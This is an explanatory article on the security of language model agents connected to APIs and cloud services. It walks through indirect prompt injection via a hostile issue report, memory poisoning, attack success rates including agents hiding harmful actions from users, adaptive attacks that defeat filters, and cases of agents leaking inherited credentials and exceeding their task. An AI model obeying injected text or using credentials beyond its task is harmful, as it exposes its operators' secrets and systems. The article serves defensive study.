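# Security risks from language model agents connected to external APIs and cloud infrastructure

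## How an agent is connected to models, APIs and cloud services

A language model agent is a language model together with a program that runs it in a loop. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for an action, such as reading a file or calling a web service, the program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another request.

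The model is usually hosted, meaning that it runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and customers reach it over the network with a paid key. The program around the model, or integration code, connects it to its tools, executes the actions and holds the credentials, which are the keys, tokens or roles that make a service accept a request as authorised. This program has other names; *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, calls it the harness. A model can only produce text, so an agent can damage an outside system only through this code, and usually does so through a service that accepted one of its credentials.

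Suppose a company keeps the code for its booking website in a repository (a shared store that records every change), alongside an issue tracker where customers can report faults. It sets up a maintenance agent that reads the reports, edits the code, runs the tests in the cloud and deploys the result to a staging system, a copy of the website where staff check changes before customers get them.

Similar products exist. According to *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, published by the code-hosting company GitHub, its agent can take on an issue, change the code on a branch (a separate line of changes) and run tests in its own temporary environment. Each session lasts at most 59 minutes. Customers can also set the agent to start whenever someone opens an issue, so that no person starts each run. The main difference is that the booking company's agent also deploys code.

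### One request, step by step

A developer types, "Fix issue 412 and put the fix on staging." The integration code combines this sentence with the company's standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the code offers to the model. Here they include `read_issue`, `edit_file`, `run_tests` and `deploy_staging`. Each tool definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the function's arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that these definitions go into the model's input as text and that the customer pays for them like any other input.

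The integration code then sends everything to the provider's API. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The request includes an API key, a long secret string that the provider uses to identify and bill the customer's account. Many programs read the key from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Deno's tutorial *Build an agent with tool use* does this. Some companies send requests through a gateway, a service that forwards them to several model providers and stores the key for each provider.

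The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function. For the maintenance agent, it might be `{"name": "read_issue", "arguments": {"number": 412}}`. At this point nothing has happened to the issue tracker. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the schema and later the result, but never the code that connects them.

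The integration code looks up `read_issue`, attaches a credential and sends a request to the tracker's API. The credential here is a token for OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise a program to act on their account without giving it their password. An authorisation server issues the token, and the token's scopes define which operations it permits. The token need not enter the model's input, because the integration code adds it after the model has output the operation's name.

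The company could write its own code for the tracker's API, or it could use a connector, a component that exposes one outside service to an agent. The common standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to its architecture page, MCP divides the work between a host, which is the agent's own application, and servers, which are the connectors. The host opens a separate client for each server, keeps the full conversation, enforces the security policy and obtains the user's consent. Each server is supposed to receive only the information it needs and to have no view into the other servers. The design of the loop leaves a gap in this separation, because whatever one server returns enters the conversation, and only the host can stop the model from copying it into the arguments of a call to another server.

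How a connector gets its credential depends on where it runs. The Model Context Protocol makes authorisation optional. If a remote server requires it, the client sends an access token with every request, and the server must reject any token issued for a different recipient. A local server, which runs as a process on the same machine as the client, takes its credentials from the environment.

A revision of the standard on 28 July 2026 also changed what a company can check in requests on their way to a connector. The release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe a protocol without sessions, in which each request carries all the information a server needs to answer it. Requests over the network must now include their method and tool names in the HTTP headers, the short lines before the content of a web request. A checkpoint between agent and connector can therefore refuse every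 call to `deploy_staging`, for example, without parsing the rest of the message. The notes report close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits. Automated builds probably account for a good part of these, so the figure is a rough guide to how many agents are running.

The tracker returns the text of issue 412, in which a customer complains that the calendar shows the wrong day. The integration code labels this result with the tool call's identifier and sends the model a new request. In the cycle that Anthropic documents, the new request contains the original messages, the model's previous response and the result. The model then produces the next tool call, perhaps to open the calendar's source file, and the cycle repeats as long as the model's response ends in a tool call.

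The provider can run the loop for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, so a single request from the customer may trigger several searches before any response arrives. The customer's integration code then cannot inspect a call before it runs.

### Tests, cloud permissions and deployment

After editing the calendar code, the model calls `run_tests`, and the integration code starts the company's test programs in a container. A container gives a program its own files and processes, but the program still shares the machine's operating-system core with other programs.

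The tests need sample bookings from the company's cloud storage, so the container has a cloud role, which is a named set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. According to *Common scenarios for IAM roles*, part of the documentation for Amazon Web Services (AWS), roles remove the need to share or maintain long-term keys. A program takes on the role by requesting temporary credentials. AWS explains that a program running on one of its rented machines gets these credentials from instance metadata, an information service available to software on that machine.

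This is convenient, but the permissions come with the machine and were not granted specifically for issue 412. A test script the model has just written may be able to collect the same credentials as the program they were meant for. Security engineers call such permissions ambient authority.

The tests also download software packages from a public registry, so the container needs some egress (network traffic that leaves an environment). The container has to send a request to receive a package, but secrets can also get out through egress. GitHub puts a firewall around its own agent by default, citing the risk of data leaving.

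Once the tests pass, the model calls `deploy_staging`. The integration code pushes the changes to a branch and starts the company's CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, a set of scripts that builds the software, tests it and installs it on a target system whenever the code changes. The pipeline runs on separate machines with its own deployment credential, which the maintenance agent never holds. But the agent writes the code that the pipeline runs and, depending on the set-up, may also be able to edit the pipeline's scripts. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this privilege amplification: an agent in a tightly confined container can trigger work in an environment with far broader permissions.

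### The difference from an ordinary API client

Nearly everything in this chain is older than language models. For decades, companies have used scripts with the same kinds of tokens and roles to read trackers, run tests and deploy software. But a programmer fixes an ordinary script's sequence of calls in advance, so a reviewer can read the script, list every call it could make and limit its permissions to those calls.

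In an agent, a model chooses the sequence of calls at run time, based on a conversation that includes text written by strangers. OpenAI says that by default the model decides when to use tools and how many to use. Developers can restrict this by forcing a particular function, allowing only a subset of the tools for one request, or switching on a strict mode that makes every call match its schema. Strict mode controls only the form of a call, so a call to `deploy_staging` with a well-formed branch name passes even if nobody wanted a deployment.

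Input can also change what ordinary programs do, and attackers have long exploited this, for example by typing database commands into web forms. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article for software developers, argues that language models offer "no rigorous way to separate instructions from data". A developer's instruction and a customer's complaint are both part of a single text that the model continues. Even if the integration code labels the complaint as information only, the model may still act on it.

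### Privileges and trust boundaries

Goel describes an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which they run and P the authority and privileges available to the agent. In the example, M is the hosted model, T consists of `read_issue` and its companions, E is the container with its network connection, and P is whatever the OAuth token and the cloud role permit. Goel claims that risk arises when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires and the surplus spreads through the tool calls, particularly under the influence of untrusted input.

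In this informal model, if N is the set of privileges that the task needs, the exposure is P \ N, the privileges in P that are not in N. Issue 412 requires permission to read one report, change one branch, run the tests and start a staging deployment. If the token covers all the company's repositories, every other repository is in P \ N. If the cloud role can delete the stored bookings as well as read them, the permission to delete them is also in P \ N. The rule of least privilege is to keep P close to N.

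This seems right as a guide to where to look first, and Goel illustrates it with a small experiment on a single model, but it is not a full account of the risk. Nobody knows N exactly before the agent starts, because the model works out the steps as it goes, and if a company guesses too low, the agent stops halfway. P is also larger than the agent's own credentials suggest, because it includes what the pipeline will do on the agent's behalf. Even an agent with P equal to N can do harm. The maintenance agent must be able to change the calendar code, so it can also break the calendar.

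P matters most at trust boundaries, the points where text or requests pass between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, singles out two of them. One lies where outside content enters the model's input. The other lies where the model's output reaches a system that will execute it, and there the survey treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before anything runs. The maintenance agent has several more:

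| Boundary | What crosses it | Credential in use |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker to model input | Text that any customer may have written | OAuth token, for reading |
| Company to model provider | The conversation, including source code | Model API key |
| Model output to integration code | Tool calls | None yet; the code adds one if it executes the call |
| Integration code to repository and connectors | Edits, comments, queries | OAuth token, for writing |
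| Container to cloud account and internet | Test data, package downloads | Cloud role, for the cloud account |
| Repository to pipeline | Changed code and scripts | The pipeline's deployment credential |

According to GitHub, its agent is restricted at several of these points. The agent responds only to people who can write to the repository, and it filters out hidden characters that could carry instructions invisible to a human reader. It can work in only one repository and push to only one branch. It has no access to the pipeline's secrets and receives only those that an administrator has set aside for agents. When it proposes a change, someone with write access has to approve the pipeline run. GitHub's description gives no figures for how well these restrictions withstand attacks.

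### Where the risk comes from

Goel's analysis assumes an agent that is "benign but fallible", infrastructure that works as intended, and attackers who can only influence what the agent reads. It therefore leaves out tampered software and thieves who never interact with the agent. Sorting the risks by origin covers both, and is useful in practice because a defence against risks from one origin often does nothing about risks from another.

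Hostile data is the source of harm most specific to agents. In a prompt injection, the model follows text in the data an agent reads as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a customer might file an issue report that also tells the agent to post the company's configuration file as a public comment. If the model makes a tool call that posts the file, the agent has become what security researchers call a confused deputy, because it used its own permission to read the file on behalf of a customer who had none. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and to build the rest of the system accordingly.

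A malicious or compromised component can do harm even when the issue report is harmless. The connector may copy the tokens that pass through it, the gateway may record conversations, or a package that the tests download may run its own code inside the container. Dehghantanha distinguishes attackers who tamper with software the agent depends on from attackers who take over a service the agent already trusts. Running a connector in a container helps if the connector is malicious or compromised, but *Agentic AI and Security* points out that it does nothing about a malicious issue report that a sound connector delivers.

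Someone who steals a credential can use it without the agent. With the model key, the thief can run prompts at the company's expense, and with the OAuth token, they can read the repository from their own machine. The model's instructions, the tool list and the approval steps in the integration code don't prevent this, because the service responds to requests that carry a valid credential. The potential loss depends on what the credential lets someone read, change or destroy, and on how long it stays valid. A cloud role's temporary credentials expire automatically, but an API key may work until somebody revokes it.

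Finally, things can go wrong without an attacker. The model may misread the issue and delete bookings it mistook for test data, or an administrator may give the container the role meant for the live website. A provider's outage may interrupt the agent between two steps of a deployment. An agent may also go beyond its task by working around an obstacle that its operators meant as a prohibition but never enforced in code.

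An incident can start in one of these ways and continue in another. For example, a hostile issue report might lead the agent to print its OAuth token in a test log, and anyone who reads the log can then use the token directly. Deleting the issue report then does little, because the token remains valid until it expires or the company revokes it.

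## Untrusted data that turns into unauthorised API calls

An attacker who can't log in to an agent can still write something the agent will read. Web pages, emails, issue reports and code comments all end up in the model's input, and any of them can contain an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, stress that the application's own logic puts the hostile text into the model's input. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the agent's chat window, and at the booking company only developers can do that.

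### From an issue report to an API call

Suppose issue 413 describes a real fault in the booking form, but one paragraph tells the agent to copy a private settings file into a public comment. Someone with an ordinary customer account filed it. A developer who has only skimmed the issue asks the agent to fix it.

1. The model calls `read_issue`, and the integration code fetches the report with the OAuth token.
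2. The integration code appends the report to the conversation, below the company's standing instructions and the developer's request.
3. The model follows the hostile paragraph. It outputs a call to read the settings file, and then a call to post a comment containing the file's text.
4. The integration code finds that both calls match their schemas and attaches the token to each.
5. The repository and the tracker check the token, find that its scopes cover both operations, and carry them out.

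Every check in this chain passes because the requests do come from the company's agent. The services cannot verify whose instructions prompted those requests, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

The failure happens at step 3. The model receives the developer's request and the customer's report as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Any labels around the report are tokens too. Training can make the model tend to give less weight to instructions between such labels, but some wording of the report may overcome that tendency. The report also has to have some influence, because the agent uses it to decide which file to open.

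Many security engineers compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can keep the two apart. A language model doesn't distinguish between them, because for the model there is only ever the "next token". David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

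He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on a language model. To judge the impact, he says, developers should ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of the sites had protection, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

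The next-token argument shows that there is no guarantee that the model itself will prevent untrusted data from causing unauthorised API calls. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and a low enough success rate might be acceptable for many uses.

### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

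One of Willison's cases follows nearly the same path as issue 413. GitHub's official MCP connector could read both the user's private repositories and public issues, which an attacker could have filed. Researchers showed that a hostile public issue could lead an agent to fetch private information and leak it through a pull request (a proposal to change code). This one connector supplied all three conditions. Willison lists 17 products and features affected by this kind of attack since April 2023, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT.

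Willison describes a later case, reported by the security firm PromptArmor, in which the three conditions came from different sources. The untrusted content was a web page with a programming guide, the private data were credentials and code in the user's workspace, and the data could leave through a browser that Google's code editor Antigravity could operate.

In principle, removing any one condition prevents the theft. Vendors usually remove the third by closing the route out. According to Willison, they fixed almost all of his cases promptly, mostly in this way. Closing every route is difficult because any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link can carry data out. The maintenance agent could send data through public comments or its connection for package downloads. Routes that the task needs can also carry stolen data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper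 on defences for companies, gives the example of a confined agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can still put sensitive data into a plausible message.

The other two conditions are no easier to remove. The agent has to read the company's source code to repair it, and that code is private data. Staff could rewrite every customer report before the agent sees it, but error logs and documentation for third-party packages also contain text written by strangers.

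Even complete success would stop only theft. A hostile report could still get the maintenance agent to weaken the login check in the website's code without sending any data out. Two conditions are enough for this kind of harm: untrusted content and a tool that can do damage. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes several such actions. In one, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses it. In another, a coding agent inserts a backdoor while fixing a bug. These examples don't contradict Willison's claim, which is about theft, but a company that used his three conditions as its only test could approve an agent that strangers can use to damage the website.

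David C relays a broader rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This covers damage as well as theft. If the rule were applied strictly, though, once the maintenance agent had opened a customer's report it could do only what a customer can do, and customers can't edit the code. The company would need a person, or a second program with its own checks, between reading the report and changing the website.

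### Instructions that stay in memory

In this example, the hostile text disappears when the conversation ends. But many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that the integration code searches when a new task begins. Suppose the agent saves a note based on issue 413, such as a rule to run a certain script first when there is a booking fault. Weeks later, when another developer asks for something harmless, the integration code may add that note to the model's input. The note remains even if someone deletes the issue, and it may look like the company's own advice unless the integration code has recorded where it came from.

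In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such notes influence an agent's choice of tools. In their model, an attack has two phases. First, the attacker gets the agent to write a rule into its memory. Later, during a harmless task, the agent retrieves the rule, which changes which tools it calls or in what order. Storing the rule doesn't count as a successful attack by itself.

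To be sure that memory caused the change, the researchers cleared the conversation between the two phases. They compared agents given a malicious note, a harmless note or no note, using GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two common software frameworks. For each framework, they selected 36 tools and paired a safe version of each with a risky one. Agents with a harmless note or no note never deviated, while those with the malicious note chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of cases and ran steps in the wrong order in 52.8% to 69.4%. The effect on tool choice lasted more than 30 rounds.

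These rates are far higher than those for injections within one conversation, partly because of the experiment's design. The attacker wrote to the memory by talking to the agent, and the stored rule looked like a user's preference, which an agent with memory is supposed to follow. A customer who can only file an issue faces an extra obstacle, since the agent must first save something from the report. The experiment does show that a rule already in memory usually determines which tool the agent picks. Developers should therefore intervene earlier, by restricting what the agent may write to memory and recording the source of each note, so that the integration code can keep strangers' text out of later tasks.

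### Success rates in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, held with government institutes and model developers. Each of the 41 scenarios placed a model partway through an ordinary task and let the participant write one piece of outside text. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. They could try repeatedly and see the agent's response before submitting an attack for judging. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the action and then concealed it from the user in its final message.

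The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two main waves, which covered 37 scenarios, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so persistent attackers kept finding attacks that worked.

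Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know the tools' names. The rates are too low in one respect, because they exclude harmful actions that the agent did not conceal, which still damage a company. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those.

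In July 2026 Anthropic published figures for its model Claude Opus 5 in three settings. The attacker in the first two is Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to improve its attacks. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, after tuning on earlier models in the same scenarios | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios |
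| Operating a computer by screen and mouse | Shade, after tuning directly on the test cases | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Web browser | Professional testers | 10 in each of 129 environments | 3.70% of attempts; 11 environments | None |

In the first two settings, the safeguards are probes that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. The browser safeguards also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The model's predecessor, Opus 4.8, did much worse without safeguards, at 7.03% in coding and 31.5% in the browser.

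Anthropic also ran a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the attacks couldn't adapt to either model.

A low attack success rate in one setting doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, also by Anthropic, succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts but in 29.7% of browser attempts without safeguards. VentureBeat noted a similar spread in the figures for Opus 4.8, and added that other developers don't publish theirs by setting. A buyer who sees only an overall percentage can't tell which setting it describes.

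Such tests quickly become outdated. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had repeated its competition several times by August 2026, and it also runs a three-week public bug bounty for the integration code of agents in production.

### Repeated exposure

Even a low rate can add up. If an agent gives way with probability p each time it reads a hostile text, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is

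1 − (1 − p)^n.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0% in the competition, so the formula gives a chance of at least one success over 500 exposures of 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 50,000. None of the tests above is large enough to confirm a rate that low. Even the browser test of Opus 5, which found no weak environment among 129, is statistically compatible with up to about 2% of all such environments being weak.

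The measurements contradict the assumption that attempts are independent. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, summarised in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks broke through Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, whereas 200 independent attempts per scenario at the 0.56% success rate would have produced a success in about 27. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from a single scenario.

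Apparently some combinations of task and tool are vulnerable and most are not. When p varies like this, using its average in the formula gives too high a result, because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p. In the extreme case, 1% of set-ups always fail and the rest never do. A company that runs one set-up then has a 1% chance of failure, whether it is exposed once or 500 times.

So 99.3% is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. But the clustering also helps attackers. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Someone who has found a text that works can try it on every agent with a similar set-up. A company has a chance to notice while the attacker is still searching for such a text. David C recommends logging tool calls and responding to failed ones, since an attacker will probably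 need several tries.

### Training and filters against adaptive attackers

Two common defences don't change the agent's design. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in data, or they can filter whatever the agent reads, usually with a smaller model. Both often get excellent results in the papers that introduce them, where researchers test them on a fixed list of known attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). They adapted the attack to each defence. In their search method, for example, a language model suggests variations of an attack, the program scores them, and the best go into the next round. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive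 attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. One marks off text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive search 96%. Adaptive search got past three of the four filters in more than 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked many harmless ones.

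Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the data, and MELON flags it. A search-based attack evaded MELON by finding texts that triggered the harmful call only in the first run. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when they did.

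The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in tests of filters, access to the filter's confidence score. A customer who files issue reports has neither. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attackers, but they mainly argue that a fixed test can't show that a defence is robust. Willison is harsher about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web application security.

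Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason for its adaptive tests, and the results for Opus 5 suggest that models have become harder to attack with prompt injection since 2025. The computer-use test is the best evidence for this, because Shade tuned its attacks directly on the test cases and still succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios. The coding result is weaker evidence, because the attacker had practised on earlier models.

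The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a stronger conclusion from the browser result, though it also mentioned OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The headline seems premature. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both the probes and the classifier, but Nasr and colleagues also got past several filters combined. Anthropic was also still setting up the bug bounty in which outsiders attack Opus 5 directly when it published its figures.

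### Keeping the plan apart from the data

A different approach accepts that hostile text will sometimes control the model that reads it, and limits what that model can cause. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced the best-known design of this kind in 2025 under the name CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). It is not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, and five people worked on both papers. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

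1. A planning model receives the user's request, but none of the untrusted text, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter hands the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value in a set format, such as an email address.
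4. The interpreter stores each value with tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a short function in Python) inspects the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If a developer asks the maintenance agent to acknowledge issue 413, the plan might be:

```
report = read_issue(413)
page = ask_quarantined_model("Which page has the fault?", report)
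post_comment(413, "We are looking at the fault on " + page)
```

The hostile paragraph can't add a call that reads the settings file, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the report. If the program did read that file for some other reason, the tags would mark its contents as staff-only, and a policy on `post_comment` could block their publication. The paragraph can still change the value of `page`, so that the comment names the wrong page. In a payment, the altered value might be an account number, and only the policy could stop the money from going to the wrong account.

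It is less clear how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for injections against agents, at "comparable task performance", but gives no figure. The reduction probably varies a great deal with the kind of work. CaMeL suits jobs whose steps follow from the request. It suits debugging less well, because each step depends on what the last one turned up, and a planner that can't see the report or the error messages has little information to plan with. Developers also have to write the policies, and the restricted Python leaves out ordinary constructions such as arbitrary `while` loops.

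Nikolaou and colleagues object that CaMeL checks policies call by call, while the program is already running. It has no natural way to state a rule about the whole sequence, and a plan that breaks a rule at its last step fails only after the agent has paid for all the others. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a finite-state machine and checks it before anything runs. In its notation, the rule that the maintenance agent must not deploy before testing would read

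A[¬call_deploy_staging U call_run_tests],

meaning that on every path through the plan (A), no deployment happens until (U) the tests have run. If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path to the planning model, which tries again. The check allows for any number of repetitions of a loop, so it rejects some safe plans as well.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove anything about where information flows. CaMeL also trusts the user's request and the output of some tools, so if a developer pastes a customer's paragraph into the request, that text goes straight to the planning model. Related designs include Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems of several agents.

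The booking company's hardest case is fixing faults that customers report, which is what it bought the agent to do. A model has to read the customer's report and write code, so the value that comes back from quarantine is a program. A policy that rejects all code derived from customers' text makes the agent useless, but accepting that code lets a stranger influence what the tests and the pipeline execute. The damage depends on which credentials the code can use.

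## Credentials and permissions that agents inherit

Even if the booking company chooses the scopes of the agent's OAuth token carefully, the agent may have much more authority than the token grants, because it also inherits credentials from its machine, account and pipeline.

### Authority that nobody granted

When one program starts another, the operating system normally gives the new program a copy of the first one's environment variables. If the integration code has the model API key and a database password in its environment, every test script it starts gets both. Mounted secrets are exposed in much the same way, because the platform that runs the container places keys or passwords in it as files, which any program with read permission can open. Any program that can query a cloud machine's metadata service can use the machine's role.

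Goel distinguishes this ambient authority from a mismatch between an agent's tools and its purpose. If an agent only has to edit files but also has a shell (a tool that runs any command), the company can remove the shell. A coding agent needs the shell to run tests, so the problem in that case is the credentials that every shell command inherits. In one of Goel's scenarios, a repository's README file contains suggested commands for the code analysis. The agent runs them, and they send the inherited credentials to an attacker's server.

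A shared enterprise account can give users access to data that their own accounts can't open. Suppose the booking company lets all its staff ask the agent questions, and the agent looks up the answers through one company account. A receptionist who can't open the payments repository can ask the agent what is in it, and so can anyone who takes over the receptionist's login. This can happen even when the agent does what its users ask and every service it contacts works as designed.

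The agent can also gain the pipeline's privileges indirectly. The pipeline runs code that the agent wrote, and a failed step may print an API key in logs that the agent then reads. Goel adds that an agent may start several workflows in a row and so bypass an approval step that would normally stop a deployment.

Permissions also outlive the reasons for granting them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six government agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Its owners review those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. A related problem occurs when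 software checks a permission only at start-up, so an old "allow" remains in force after circumstances change.

There are no good figures for how common all this is. NVIDIA's security testers assessed a number of agents over six months and list secrets exposed in plain text among the failures they typically found in the agents they could exploit. The security company GitGuardian says the usual places for such secrets are `.env` files, the folder where AWS tools keep their keys, shell command history, and connector configuration files.

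When an agent uses a hosted model, reading a file of credentials discloses them to the model's provider, because the integration code sends the file's contents there. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, recounts a test in which a researcher recorded the traffic of xAI's coding agent Grok Build. The traffic contained a decoy API key and database password from a `.env` file, both unaltered.

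### Goel's experiment

Goel tested whether an agent misuses authority of this kind. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, sending web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with a defence chosen for that scenario, for 80 runs in total. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool it didn't need, reading a secret or sending data out.

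| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs | Runs that leaked a secret | Task success | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the shell where file tools would do | List of permitted tools | 40% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 70% → 60% | +36.4 s |
| Repository files contain injected instructions | Content filter | 90% → 50% | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% | +3,218.6 s |
| Environment variables contain secrets | Removal of the secrets from the environment | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | +22.7 s |
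| Pipeline scripts send secrets out | Policy check | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | −207.9 s |

In the last three scenarios, the undefended agent completed its task in all 30 runs but leaked secrets in 29 of them, so checking only whether it had completed the task would not have revealed the leaks.

The three defences that reached zero don't depend on the model's judgement. The first withholds the shell, the second removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the third blocks the operation by rule. The policy check also saved time, because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. The content filter has to detect hostile text, which Goel notes is hard to tell from legitimate input when it sits among material the task needs. The filter also added almost 54 minutes, because the agent kept retrying around the filtered content. Goel doesn't make clear whether the times are for one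 run or for all ten.

These numbers are rough. With ten runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. If the content filter had no effect, a difference as large as the one between 90% and 50% would occur by chance about one time in seven. The drop in task success from 70% to 60% reflects a difference of one run. The first row also counts something much milder than the others, since using a shell unnecessarily harmed nobody.

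The design also favours the defences, because Goel wrote the synthetic tasks, knew how each would go wrong and picked a remedy to match. Removing every secret from the environment has little downside when the task needs none of them, but the booking company's tests need access to the sample bookings. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration on one model and leaves production systems, where legitimate work requires broader authority, to later research. It seems safe to conclude that an agent with secrets in its environment may well expose them during ordinary work, and that removing the unneeded ones does little harm, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to other agents.

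### Two cases from a security vendor

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents that the security company NordLayer says it observed with its monitoring product, AI Scout. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the companies involved, and NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories.

In the first incident, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for the GitLab access token it needed. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service. Later it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it listed all the computer's environment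 variables and exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

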